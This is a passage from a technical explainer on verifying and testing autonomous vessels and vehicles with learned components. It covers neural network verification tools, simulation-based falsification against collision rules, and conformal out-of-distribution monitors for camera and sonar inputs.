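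Verisig, from the University of Pennsylvania, uses a different method for networks that use smooth curves instead of ReLUs. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, solves the quadratic differential equation *σ*′ = *σ*(1 − *σ*). Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues use this fact to convert the network into a hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines continuous change with sudden switches. Engineers already model many vehicles as hybrid systems, so a single analysis can cover both the network and the vehicle.

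### From one command to a whole manoeuvre

A safe speed does not prevent a collision if the vehicle keeps heading for the obstacle. To prove that a manoeuvre is safe, the program has to close the loop between the controller and the vehicle. It starts with *X*₀, the set of states in which the vehicle might begin, and repeats these steps for each control period *k*:

1. Work out what the sensors could report from any state in *X*ₖ.
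2. Push that set through the network to obtain *U*ₖ, the set of possible commands.
3. Apply the vehicle model to obtain the next set of states. For a linear model this is *X*ₖ₊₁ = *AX*ₖ + *BU*ₖ, where *A* describes how the vehicle moves by itself and *B* how it responds to commands.
4. Check whether *X*ₖ₊₁ overlaps the unsafe set.

Some vehicles run a similar computation on board to decide when a backup controller should take over, but at design time the program can take hours.

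Small errors grow quickly in this loop. Suppose a vehicle starts within 1 metre of its course and the controller halves the deviation every period. After ten periods, the vehicle is within a millimetre of its course. But an interval analysis that treats position and correction as independent includes cases where a vehicle 1 metre to the right receives the correction meant for one on the left. The computed range of positions therefore grows by half every period. After ten periods it extends 58 metres to each side, so the analysis cannot prove that the controller keeps the vehicle near its course.

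### The underwater vehicle study

Taylor Johnson's group at Vanderbilt applied this method to a simulated underwater vehicle for pipeline inspection. A DARPA contract partly funded the work. In *Case Study*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2020) set out to prove that the vehicle stays more than 2 metres from the centre of a box-shaped obstacle with 1-metre edges until it has passed the obstacle.

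The component under study was a collision-avoidance network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons, trained by reinforcement learning. Its inputs are the distance to the obstacle and the closest point of approach, a measure of how near the vehicle will come if it holds its course. Its outputs determine the change of heading and the speed. The group analysed this network exactly as it ran in the simulator, but the rest of the vehicle was too complicated, so they replaced it:

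- In place of the forward-looking sonar, a network with seven hidden layers of ten neurons calculated the controller's two inputs from the positions of vehicle and obstacle.
- A network with 50 hidden neurons replaced the nonlinear function that scales the controller's outputs.
- A linear model with eight states, fitted to recorded manoeuvres, replaced the vehicle's dynamics and its PID controller. It left out depth, which the vehicle holds constant.

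| Start of the scenario | Result | Time covered |
|---|---|---|
| Course already clear of the obstacle | Proved | 24 s |
| Course towards the middle of the obstacle | Proved | 30 s |
| Within 17 m, heading towards the obstacle | Inconclusive | Stopped at 11 s |
| Farther away, with room for a small early turn | Proved, never closer than 12 m | 29 s |

The third scenario is inconclusive because of an approximation. The group computed the output sets of all three networks exactly, but this produces more and more stars over time, so they merged the vehicle's possible states into a single box after every one-second step. The overlap with the unsafe set at 11 seconds could be a real collision course or a result of the merging.

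The three proofs are narrower than the table suggests. Each starts from a set extending only 0.0001 either side of each state value, so it covers little more than a single starting point. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues argue that the results carry over to any case with the same distance and closest point of approach, because the controller has no other inputs. This is true of the controller's first command, but the path afterwards also depends on how the vehicle is already moving, which those two inputs do not fully describe.

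The model's error matters too. On a recorded trajectory, the linear model differed from the simulator by about 0.6 metres on average, which the group considered small for a 2-metre vehicle. But if the middle of the vehicle is 2 metres from the centre of the box and its bow points at a corner, the gap between them is only 0.3 metres. Because the average error is larger than this gap, the simulated vehicle could touch the box on a path that only just passes the proof. Adding the largest expected error to the required distance would help, and the fourth scenario would easily pass such a test. However, the 0.6 metres was measured against a simulator rather than a real vehicle.

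The related guarantee that Ruchkin and colleagues at Pennsylvania used for their monitors concerns following the pipe rather than avoiding an obstacle.

### How far closed-loop proofs reach

In 2026, participants in an annual friendly competition applied four tools to 12 problems, according to Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. NNV and Verisig, which had taken part in earlier years, did not compete. The largest problems had 12 state variables, about as many as a simple model of a ship moving in waves needs. No problem ran longer than 40 seconds.

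CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, proved 14 of 23 cases, disproved seven and left two open. It needed 33 seconds to prove that a quadrotor with 12 states reaches its target altitude and stays there within a period of 5 seconds. It could not settle a spacecraft docking problem with only four states. Simulated spacecraft seemed stable, but the computed reachable set "explodes over time". The docking problem has a much longer time horizon and a starting area 36 metres on each side, whereas the quadrotor starts within 0.4 metres of a point. The number of states alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a problem is to verify. CORA also solved a problem of balancing a pole on a cart, but only after its developers shrank each side of the starting set to 40% of its original length, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

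The way a neural network is trained can make it much easier to verify. Two controllers for the same navigation task had the same layers and neurons, but one was trained in the ordinary way, on single points, and the other on whole sets of uncertain states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. A developer who plans to verify a controller should therefore consider verification when choosing how to train it.

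Engineers can also avoid the growth of errors by looking for an invariant set, a set of safe states that the vehicle never leaves once it is inside. They only need to prove that one step from any state in the set ends inside the set, and the result then holds for an unlimited time. The 2026 network competition included 12 such problems, with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. Finding a suitable set is difficult, and the vehicle model must still be correct.

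### What the network tools could prove by 2026

That competition, VNN-COMP, tests networks without a vehicle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 regular benchmarks. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 regular problems, or 94%, while NNV came fifth with 1,991. α,β-CROWN uses a graphics processor to compute linear upper and lower bounds for the neurons and splits the cases it cannot decide.

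Small controllers are no longer very hard to verify. One benchmark consists of 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. Some of its verification problems originally took days to solve, or the solver never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The underwater vehicle's controller is smaller than these networks, with 64 hidden neurons and two inputs.

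Verification results for image networks are mixed. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 for two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. The comparison is not entirely fair, since some of the VGG16 problems change a single pixel and the transformer benchmark excludes easy cases. Still, the number of neurons that could switch on or off within the input set matters more than the network's size, and transformers also contain operations that are harder to enclose than a ReLU.

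The benchmark closest to a vessel's obstacle detector uses a simplified version of YOLO, a widely used object detector, on 52-by-52-pixel images. The property to be proved is that at least one predicted box still identifies the same object after small changes to the image. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases.

Verifiers have faults of their own. Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect answer or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools, including one for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner. The competition had little chance of exposing a false proof there because the designers had removed the problems with easily found counterexamples, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with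 the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second with no incorrect answers. An assurance case is stronger if two independent tools agree. The organizers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

The network in the proof must also match the one on the vehicle. Developers often round a network's weights to fit it on a small computer, which slightly changes its outputs. Tumlin and colleagues extended NNV to cover such changes in the weights. They allowed the weights in one layer of a digit classifier to vary by an amount corresponding to eight-bit rounding. NNV proved that the classification stayed correct for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method.

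For networks too large for an exact proof, NNV offers a probabilistic mode. It runs the network on sampled inputs and calculates a region that will contain the output for a new sample with a stated probability. This works for any type of network, but it is weaker evidence than an exact proof because the guarantee permits rare failures and applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the samples.

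### What a sonar image should contain

In the underwater vehicle study, a small network calculated the obstacle's distance from known positions, not sonar images. The proofs therefore don't cover cases where a sonar network mistakes a rock for open water.

To include perception in a proof, engineers would need a mathematical description of the images that the sensor could produce from each position. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) call the lack of such models a central challenge for aircraft that land by camera. Sonar is no easier to model. In *Verifiably Robust Sonar Perception*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2021) set out to estimate an underwater vehicle's distance from a pipeline and verify that estimate. They noted that sonar scans are noisy and contain many values, and that someone would first have to design realistic simulated sonar and realistic disturbances.

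Most proofs about images therefore concern a simpler property called local robustness. The engineer takes one correctly classified image, allows every pixel to change slightly, and proves that the classification stays the same. In the transformer benchmark, the allowed change is 1/255 of the brightness range. Another benchmark in the competition models the movement of an indoor robot's camera, but by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A vessel rolling in a swell moves its camera much farther. Sediment or a different brand of sonar changes the image in ways that can't be described by a small limit on how much each pixel changes.

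A generator network can provide a more useful set of images. In one benchmark, a network generates the view from a car, given the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from that image. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs and checks whether the estimate stays close to the true distance. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 problems. They proved the property in eight and found counterexamples in 12, where the estimate was wrong by more than the property allowed.

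For the pipeline vehicle, the inputs could be its distance and heading relative to the pipe. The proof would then cover every image the generator can produce from those inputs. But the generator is also learned, so if its training data contained no half-buried pipes, it may never produce an image of one, and the proof would not cover stretches of seabed where sediment hides half the pipe.

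## Searching for failures in simulation

A proof about a neural network usually relies on a simplified model of the vehicle. A simulator can include much more, such as camera or sonar images, the planner, the thrusters, the weather and other ships. But each run covers only one scenario, so developers have to decide how many scenarios to run and how to choose them.

### What a series of successes proves

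The simplest plan is to simulate ordinary missions and count the failures. Suppose each mission fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that *n* missions all succeed is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* successes, a developer can reject, with 95% confidence, every value of *p* that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The highest remaining value is the solution of

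(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

To show that a vehicle fails in at most one mission in 10,000, developers need about 30,000 missions without a failure. That would take two years for a ferry that makes 40 crossings a day and 82 years for an underwater vehicle that runs one mission a day. If one mission fails along the way, the requirement rises to about 47,000 missions.

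A simulator makes 30,000 runs practical, but the formula still assumes that the runs are independent and resemble future missions. Thirty thousand simulated crossings in June are poor evidence of how the software will perform in low winter sun. A hundred runs that differ only by a few centimetres in the kayak's starting position provide little more evidence than one. The software must also stay the same, so a developer who changes the planner after 20,000 runs has to start counting again.

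Published tests are often smaller than this. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) presents simulated ships that follow the collision rules and react to each other. The tests covered 4,049 critical scenarios, and no collisions occurred in traffic made up only of these ships. Even if all 4,049 scenarios had been of this kind, independent and typical of real traffic, the result would only put an upper bound of about one in 1,350 on the collision rate.

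### Turning a safety rule into a score

In most random crossings nothing comes near the ferry, so most of the runs reveal little. Falsification is a more direct method, in which a program searches for a scenario that breaks a stated rule. Developers usually write the rule in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for quantities that change over time. Its two main operators are "always" and "eventually", each with a time window. The rule that two vessels must stay more than 200 metres apart for ten minutes is

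always, for *t* from 0 to 600 seconds: *d*(*t*) > 200

where *d*(*t*) is the distance between them. The robustness score measures by how much a run satisfies or breaks the rule. For "always", it is the worst value in the window, here the smallest *d*(*t*) minus 200. For "eventually", it is the best value, because one success is enough. A negative score means a violation.

Suppose a ship heads north at 5 metres per second. (This example is invented.) A second ship starts 1,000 metres farther north and *x* metres to the east, and heads west at the same speed. The first ship must give way because the other is on its starboard side. But its program has a fault and ignores any ship more than 45 degrees off the bow. When *x* is greater than 1,000, the program therefore holds its course, and the distance is

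*d*(*t*) = √((*x* − 5*t*)² + (1000 − 5*t*)²)

which is smallest at (*x* − 1000)/√2.

| Starting distance east, *x* | Closest approach | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 m | 424 m | +224 |
| 1,400 m | 283 m | +83 |
| 1,200 m | 141 m | −59 |

A pass-or-fail test would give the same result for the first two runs, but the score falls from 224 to 83. An optimiser therefore keeps moving the second ship's start westward and finds a violation on the third run. If it continued to 1,001 metres, the ships would collide.

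The search could also miss the fault. If the optimiser began with *x* at 900 metres, the program would detect the other ship and avoid it, and small changes to *x* might never reveal the blind sector. Good tools therefore sample widely as well as moving toward lower scores. When a search finds no failures, the 3/*n* rule does not apply, because the optimiser chose each scenario using the results of earlier ones.

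### How VerifAI builds its scenarios

The toolkit VerifAI, from the University of California, Berkeley, applies falsification to vehicles with learned components. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes how the toolkit varies a small number of meaningful features, such as the position, heading and colour of each object, and uses a simulator to turn them into images. This avoids searching through millions of possible pixel values.

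The user describes the scene in Scenic, a programming language in which a few lines can place a car at random in a lane and another 5 to 8 metres behind it. VerifAI then repeats a cycle:

1. A sampler picks one scene that fits the description.
2. The simulator runs the vehicle through it.
3. A monitor scores the run against a rule in metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL.
4. An active sampler uses the score to choose the next scene. A passive sampler ignores it and spreads its choices over the whole range.

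VerifAI stores the failures in an error table, with a row for each failure and a column for each feature. Developers can search the table for features that the failures share, or use the failures to create new training images.

In one test, a simulated car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle behind some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when the estimate fell below 15 metres. The search varied the positions and orientations of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. When the broken-down vehicle was orange, the network could not detect the cones in front of it, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

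The test's rule covered only the car's distance from the cones and its path during the lane change, so the search did not need a specification of what a cone looks like in pixels. A similar test for a ferry could place an orange kayak in front of an orange buoy and check only how close the ferry comes to the kayak. Researchers have also used VerifAI on a network that steers a taxiing aircraft.

An unrelated German project, from the research organization Fraunhofer and Germany's maritime agency, has the same name. *VerifAI* (Stach, Koch and colleagues, 2024) proposes guidelines for makers and auditors of AI systems on ships. Its framework requires auditors to obtain test data that the manufacturer did not use in training. The framework does not generate scenarios, but a scenario generator could supply some of this data.

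### Why the COLREGs resist formulas

A minimum distance is easy to score, but a ship must also follow the COLREGs. In *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2025) at DNV wrote STL formulas for eight of the rules. They consider a direct translation impossible because the rules use terms such as "safe speed", "ample time" and "readily apparent". Testers have to choose the numbers, as they do for the time limit for give-way manoeuvres. For safe speed, these include weights for visibility, traffic density and distance from shore.

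Even the type of encounter can be unclear. The COLREGs give no angle at which an encounter counts as head-on, and *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) notes that earlier studies used limits of 5 or 15 degrees either side of the bow. If a ship approaches from 10 degrees to port, the encounter is head-on under the wider limit, and both ships must turn to starboard. Under the narrower limit, the ships are crossing and the one under test must hold its course, so it would fail for making the same turn. Rule 14 requires a vessel in doubt to treat the encounter as head-on, but the programmer must still decide how much uncertainty counts as doubt.

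"Good seamanship" is harder still, because it includes precautions that no rule lists. A sailor might slow down near a group of novice kayakers, or turn early because the other ship seems not to have noticed. A formula can include such a precaution only if someone thought of it beforehand. Rule 2 also permits a vessel to depart from the other rules to avoid immediate danger, so a program that checks the rules one by one may penalize the right manoeuvre. Pedersen and colleagues score Rule 2 by checking that the zones around two ships never overlap, which is a useful measure of safety but covers only a small part of seamanship.

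Pedersen and colleagues tested their formulas on a simulated ship that had to turn to starboard for a ship ahead but keep its course and speed for a second ship crossing from port. Neither of the other ships manoeuvred. When the simulated ship simply turned to starboard, it passed too close to the crossing ship and scored −1, the lowest possible score, on Rule 17, which covers the duties of the stand-on vessel. When it first turned in a full circle, all its scores were positive, but its score on Rule 8, which covers avoiding action, was only 0.01.

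The circle received the highest score for Rule 17, which normally requires a vessel to hold its course, because the formula allows the vessel to manoeuvre once the other ship is within seven minutes of the closest approach. Pedersen and colleagues only suggest the seven minutes, and with a shorter period the same circle could violate the rule. They plan to adjust such values using records of ship movements, accident reports and interviews with navigators. That should bring the formulas closer to normal practice, although this practice also includes bad habits.

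### Searching for collisions at sea

Testers also need encounters to score. *From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios* (2026) groups the existing methods for generating them by whether they use expert knowledge, traffic statistics or generative models. Templates based on the COLREGs are easy to understand and repeat, but real traffic is messier. Recorded traffic is realistic but contains few near-collisions. *Automatic traffic scenarios generation for autonomous ships collision avoidance system testing* describes a simple way to get more of them, which is to sample evenly from the possible traffic situations and then use fixed rules to pick out the hazardous ones.

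Other methods use the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (Torben et al., 2022) combines STL scores with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the score of an untested scenario and how uncertain that estimate is. The next simulation can then test a scenario where the expected score is low, or where the estimate is so uncertain that the scenario could still fail. This reduces the number of runs needed, which helps when each simulation is slow, but it works best if similar scenarios have similar scores. The blind sector in the example above breaks that assumption, because the score jumps at 45 degrees.

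A pass rate can overstate how well a ship follows a rule, because the ship also passes when the rule never applies. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* reports compliance both across all test scenarios and in only those where the rules applied. A steering network trained on random encounters complied with the give-way rules in 95.7% of 10,000 further random encounters. The rules applied in only 21% of these, and in that subset the network complied 78.3% of the time.

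The developers then tested the same network on 10,000 scenarios from a falsification search. Compliance fell to 35.9% in the scenarios where the COLREGs applied. The other ship had to obey the rules throughout, so the network was responsible for the violations. Networks trained on such scenarios complied in about 72% of these harder encounters and about 90% of the random ones. However, the retrained networks reached their destination in only about 45% of random scenarios, compared with 75% for the original. A test that measured only compliance would have missed this drop, and a ship that often fails to arrive is not yet useful even if it obeys the rules.

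In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) let a learning program steer two other ships towards the one under test. They used co-simulation, in which separately built models exchange only their inputs and outputs. A manufacturer can therefore submit a collision-avoidance program for testing without revealing its code. The learning program could give each ship it steered up to five new waypoints, and its reward favoured interception and discouraged abrupt changes of course.

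It caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic situations. The avoidance system was simplified and dealt with threats one after another, which was a known weakness. In some of the other situations, the attacking ships were too slow or too far away to reach their target. The reward had no term for obeying the COLREGs, so some of the collisions may have been mainly the attackers' fault.

A second experiment shows that comparing two systems with the same attacker can mislead. Sitorus and colleagues changed the avoidance system so that it turned to port instead of starboard, and collisions fell from 68 to 19. But after the attacker trained against both versions, it caused 55 collisions. Most of the apparent improvement occurred because the attacker had not yet learned to exploit the change. Each training run took about five days on 64 processor cores, so testing every software update this way would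 take a lot of computing time.

### From failures to a failure rate

The 68 collisions do not measure how often the ship would collide on real voyages, because real ships do not try to hit each other. Sitorus and colleagues distinguish between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The last two require a model of how often each disturbance occurs. If testers merely assume that large turns are rare, the failure they identify as most likely depends on that assumption.

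Importance sampling can estimate how often rare failures occur with fewer simulation runs. Testers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then give each failure a smaller weight to compensate. Suppose low sun coincides with a kayak ahead in one crossing in 1,000. About ten of 10,000 ordinary simulations would include this combination. Testers instead include it in 5,000 of them, and the ferry hits the kayak in 500 of those, or 10%. Multiplying this rate by how often the combination occurs gives 0.001 × 0.1, or one such collision in 10,000 crossings.

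The accuracy of the estimate depends on the figure of one in 1,000. The method also does not protect against dangers that the testers did not expect. If the other 5,000 runs, in ordinary conditions, contain no failures, the 3/*n* rule still allows up to six failures per 10,000 crossings in those conditions. The unknown part of the risk could therefore be six times as large as the part they measured.

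### From the simulator to the water

A simulated failure is often useful even if the simulator is imperfect, because engineers can inspect the run and check whether the same fault exists in the real vehicle. A simulated pass is weaker evidence, since it counts only if the simulator includes everything that could have caused a failure.

Engineers can check a simulator's model of a ship by measuring how fast the real ship turns and stops. They can also connect the real navigation software to the simulator instead of modelling it, as in the prototype described in *Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems*. Simulated sensors are harder to check, because a simulated camera must reproduce glare, spray and dirt so that they affect a particular network as they would in real images, and the simulated behaviour of other crews is harder still.

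Oliver, in *Charting the Course*, argues from experience with the UK Ministry of Defence that simulations of encounters at sea are unusually difficult to validate. Engineers can check a computer model of fluid flow by repeating the flow in a wind tunnel or a pipe, but they are very unlikely to get the same ships in the same places, with the same weather, twice. Oliver also points out that some simulators now used for autonomous vessels were built to train human crews. They run in real time, which limits the number of tests, and their images only had to convince people, so they may lack the details that cause a neural network to fail.

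Staged encounters with cooperating boats, such as those in the trials of DARPA's autonomous ship ACTUV, can be repeated to some extent, but tests in a model basin are easier to repeat. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025) describes a scale-model vessel on which researchers tested a docking controller with safety guarantees. Such experiments can reveal errors in the control software and the model of the ship's motion, but they are much weaker evidence of how well cameras work in fog or how a ship would handle traffic in a busy harbour.

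Testers can also validate a system one part at a time. *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification* (Glomsrud et al., 2024) gives each part of a ferry a contract, which states what the part may assume and what it must guarantee. A planner's contract might assume that the detector reports every kayak within 100 metres. Testers can then simulate the planner without images, because the detector's performance is a separate claim, which they must still support with images from the real harbour.

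Testers who can compare a simulation with measurements made on the water can use the difference to set a safety margin. If simulated closest approaches differ from measured ones by up to 40 metres, a robustness score of +20 is not a reliable pass, while the +83 in the earlier example is. But the 40-metre figure applies only to conditions like those in which the comparison was made. Oliver likewise says that good results in the Solent, a busy strait on England's south coast, would show only that a vessel can operate there.

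## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A vessel on a mission needs some way to detect conditions that differ from those its developers examined. It cannot compare a learned component's outputs with the right answers, because those are not available during the mission. Many monitors therefore look for inputs that differ from the training data, called out-of-distribution inputs.

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes the monitor that Vanderbilt University developed to detect inputs unlike the training data. The monitor learns only from ordinary images, whereas a network that detects failing thrusters looks for one known kind of problem.

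### From an image to a p-value

The main part of the monitor is an autoencoder, a neural network made up of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses an image into a much shorter list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that list. The developers train the autoencoder on the same images as the component it will monitor, so it becomes good at rebuilding such images and usually rebuilds others badly. The nonconformity score is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt images, added up over all pixels. If the training images show clear water, the autoencoder should distort an image of a pipe in a cloud of sediment and so produce a high score.

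A score means little until there is something to compare it with. The developers therefore set aside some ordinary images that they do not use for training, called the calibration set, and compute their scores in advance. The p-value of a new image is the share of calibration images that are at least as strange:

*p* = (calibration images with a score at least as high as the new one) / (all calibration images)

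If 20 of 2,000 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, *p* is 0.01. This method, conformal anomaly detection, guarantees that if the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the probability that its p-value falls below a chosen threshold is about equal to the threshold. This holds however bad the autoencoder is, so a bad autoencoder does not raise more false alarms, but it does miss more of the images that should raise an alarm.

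A threshold on single images would still cause false alarms too often. With a threshold of 0.01 and 20 images a second, the monitor would raise one about every five seconds.

### From p-values to an alarm

Cai and Koutsoukos use a variational autoencoder, whose encoder produces a range of possible codes for each image instead of a single code. The monitor draws *N* codes at random from this range, rebuilds *N* versions of the image and calculates a p-value for each. It then combines the p-values into one number, called a martingale. For *N* = 10 the formula is

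*M* = ∫₀¹ (*e p*₁ᵉ⁻¹)(*e p*₂ᵉ⁻¹) … (*e p*₁₀ᵉ⁻¹) d*e*

Martingales come from the mathematics of betting, and each factor is the payoff of a bet that a p-value will be small. The number *e*, between 0 and 1, determines how boldly to bet. With *e* = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, while a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. If the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for ordinary images, the average factor is exactly 1, so the bet is fair. Nobody knows the best *e* in advance, so the integral averages over all values of *e*.

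| All ten p-values | Martingale *M* | ln *M* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.1 | 38 | 3.6 |
| 0.01 | 180 million | 19.0 |

Even a large *M* for one image does not set off the alarm. The monitor keeps a running total, called a cumulative sum, which it updates with every image:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + ln *M*ₜ₋₁ − *δ*)

The published formula adds *M*, but Cai and Koutsoukos used its logarithm in their tests because *M* grows so large. The constant *δ* lowers the total *S* while the images are ordinary, and the alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a threshold *τ*. With one of their settings, *δ* = 6 and *τ* = 156, images with p-values of 0.5 or 0.1 leave the total at zero. Images with p-values of 0.01 add 13 each, so about twelve in a row raise the alarm, which takes 0.6 seconds at 20 images a second.

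If no calibration image is as strange as the new one, *p* is 0 and *M* is infinite. Counting the new image as part of the calibration set prevents this, because *p* is then at least 1 in 2,001 for a set of 2,000 images.

### A faster score

The second version of the monitor replaces the autoencoder with a network trained by deep support vector data description (SVDD). This network turns each image into a point, and training moves the points for ordinary images as close as possible to a fixed centre. The score of a new image is the squared distance between its point and that centre.

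SVDD cannot generate ten versions of an image, so it produces only one p-value at a time. The monitor therefore calculates *M* from the last *N* images. Because this window already smooths out brief disturbances, the monitor does not use a cumulative sum and raises an alarm as soon as *M* passes a threshold. Each new image needs only one pass through the network, whatever the value of *N*.

### False alarms, delay and computing time

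Cai and Koutsoukos tested both versions in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car approached a stationary car at 90 to 100 km/h from about 100 metres away. One network estimated the distance from camera images, and a second used the estimate to brake. The training images had rain settings between 0 and 20 on a scale of 100. The simulated rain changed the images but not the grip of the tyres. In one test run with heavier rain, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

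In 108 of the 200 test runs, the rain stayed at 20 or below, and in the other 92 it gradually rose above 20. Both versions detected all 92 changes. The table shows some of the settings, with delays measured from when the rain passed 20.

| Monitor | *N* | Threshold | False alarms in 108 runs | Average delay | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 42 | 2 | 0.90 s | 19 ms |
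| Autoencoder | 5 | 49 | 0 | 0.99 s | 19 ms |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 156 | 0 | 0.93 s | 37 ms |
| Autoencoder | 20 | 240 | 0 | 0.92 s | 75 ms |
| SVDD | 5 | 8 | 2 | 0.76 s | 2 ms |
| SVDD | 5 | 9 | 1 | 1.04 s | 2 ms |
| SVDD | 20 | 17 | 0 | 0.66 s | 2 ms |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays correct ones, as the two SVDD rows with *N* = 5 show. A longer window can reduce both false alarms and delay, because a single odd image then has less effect. At 90 km/h, a vehicle travels 23 metres in a delay of 0.93 seconds. Part of the delay comes from using a rain level of 20 as the cutoff, because the rain increased slowly and the images just above 20 barely differed from those just below.

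The delay also depends on how often the sensor produces an image. A camera produces nineteen images in about a second. A sonar that produced one image every two seconds would take 38 seconds to produce nineteen, longer than the 30 seconds that the pipeline vehicle's safety condition covers.

The low number of false alarms is only limited evidence of a low false alarm rate. By the 3/*n* rule, 108 runs without a false alarm are compatible with a rate as high as one in every 36 runs. A published example of an ordinary run lasts seven seconds, so there could be as many as one false alarm every four minutes. Cai and Koutsoukos chose the thresholds by searching for an average delay below 25 images. They do not mention using separate runs for this search, so the results may slightly overstate performance.

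They consider both versions fast enough for real-time use, but the autoencoder with *N* = 20 takes 75 milliseconds per image and a new image arrives every 50, so it can't keep up. These times come from a desktop computer with a graphics card, and the computer in a small underwater vehicle may well be slower. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) found in their University of York review, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, that very few papers give running times and even fewer consider the worst case. The worst case matters because a monitor that usually takes 20 milliseconds but occasionally takes 200 could detect a problem too late for the vehicle to turn in time.

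### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee on p-values assumes that the calibration images and the new images are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of seeing them. Images drawn at random from one large collection meet this assumption, but images from a moving vehicle do not, because each one looks much like the one before.

Suppose 1% of the calibration images show a bed of white shells, and these are the strangest images in the set. When the vehicle crosses such a bed, every image has a p-value of about 0.01 or less. The guarantee still holds on average over many missions, because only about 1% of all images have such low p-values. But these images arrive one after another, so *M* reaches 180 million even though the training data included this kind of seabed.

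Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that successive images are correlated. For the SVDD version, they assume that the sensor takes images much faster than the scene changes, so the images in a short window differ mainly by random noise. This does not make the p-values independent, because if the scene is unusual, all of its images are unusual.

The autoencoder version has the same problem within a single image. Cai and Koutsoukos treat the *N* p-values as independent, yet the monitor compares all *N* rebuilt versions with the same original. If the original is among the strangest 1% of ordinary images, all ten p-values will be near 0.01. The probability that *M* reaches 180 million is at most one in 180 million if the p-values are independent, but it could happen in one ordinary image out of 100 if they rise and fall together. The cumulative sum filters out isolated cases, so the monitor can still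 work well, but its false-alarm rate depends on the tuning of *δ* and *τ*. The theorem does not give that rate, so developers have to measure it on the vehicle's own data.

One response is to treat a short sequence of images as a single input. *CODiT* (2022) presents a detector that learns how ordinary sequences change over time and scores a new sequence by how far it departs from this pattern. The detector calculates several p-values for each sequence and combines them with Fisher's method, a standard statistical test. Unlike the martingale, it uses the order of the images, and it comes with a guarantee on false alarms for each sequence. Using more p-values improves detection but increases computing time proportionally. On a moving vehicle, successive sequences resemble each other, so false alarms can still come in clusters.

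In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) go further and reduce each ten-second video to its highest score, so correlation between the images within a video no longer matters. They still do not claim the guarantee, because changes in lighting, different operators and worn hardware can make later videos differ from the calibration videos.

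This solution needs much more data. If each mission counts as one example, a limit of one false alarm in 100 missions requires at least 99 calibration missions. An underwater vehicle that runs one mission a day would need more than three months of ordinary operation to complete them, during which its thrusters wear and the seasons change.

### Which score to use

Ho and colleagues built their monitor for a walking robot that reads pressure gauges with a camera. They trained two world models, networks that predict the next image in a video. They trained one on successful readings and the other on known failures, such as a gauge hidden behind a pipe. The monitor classifies a video as a success if it fits only the success model, a known failure if it fits only the failure model, and an anomaly, such as glare or blur, if it fits neither. The robot can then respond differently in each case, for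 example by returning later to a hidden gauge or zooming in on a blurred one.

The best practical score was the error in predicting the next image's compressed code. With thresholds at the 90th percentile of the calibration scores, the monitor correctly classified 48 of 53 anomalies, 34 of 37 known failures and 41 of 45 successes. At the 95th percentile, it correctly classified 41 of the anomalies and 34 of the successes. The 90th percentile was the best of three that Ho and colleagues tried, so the monitor might be less accurate on new videos.

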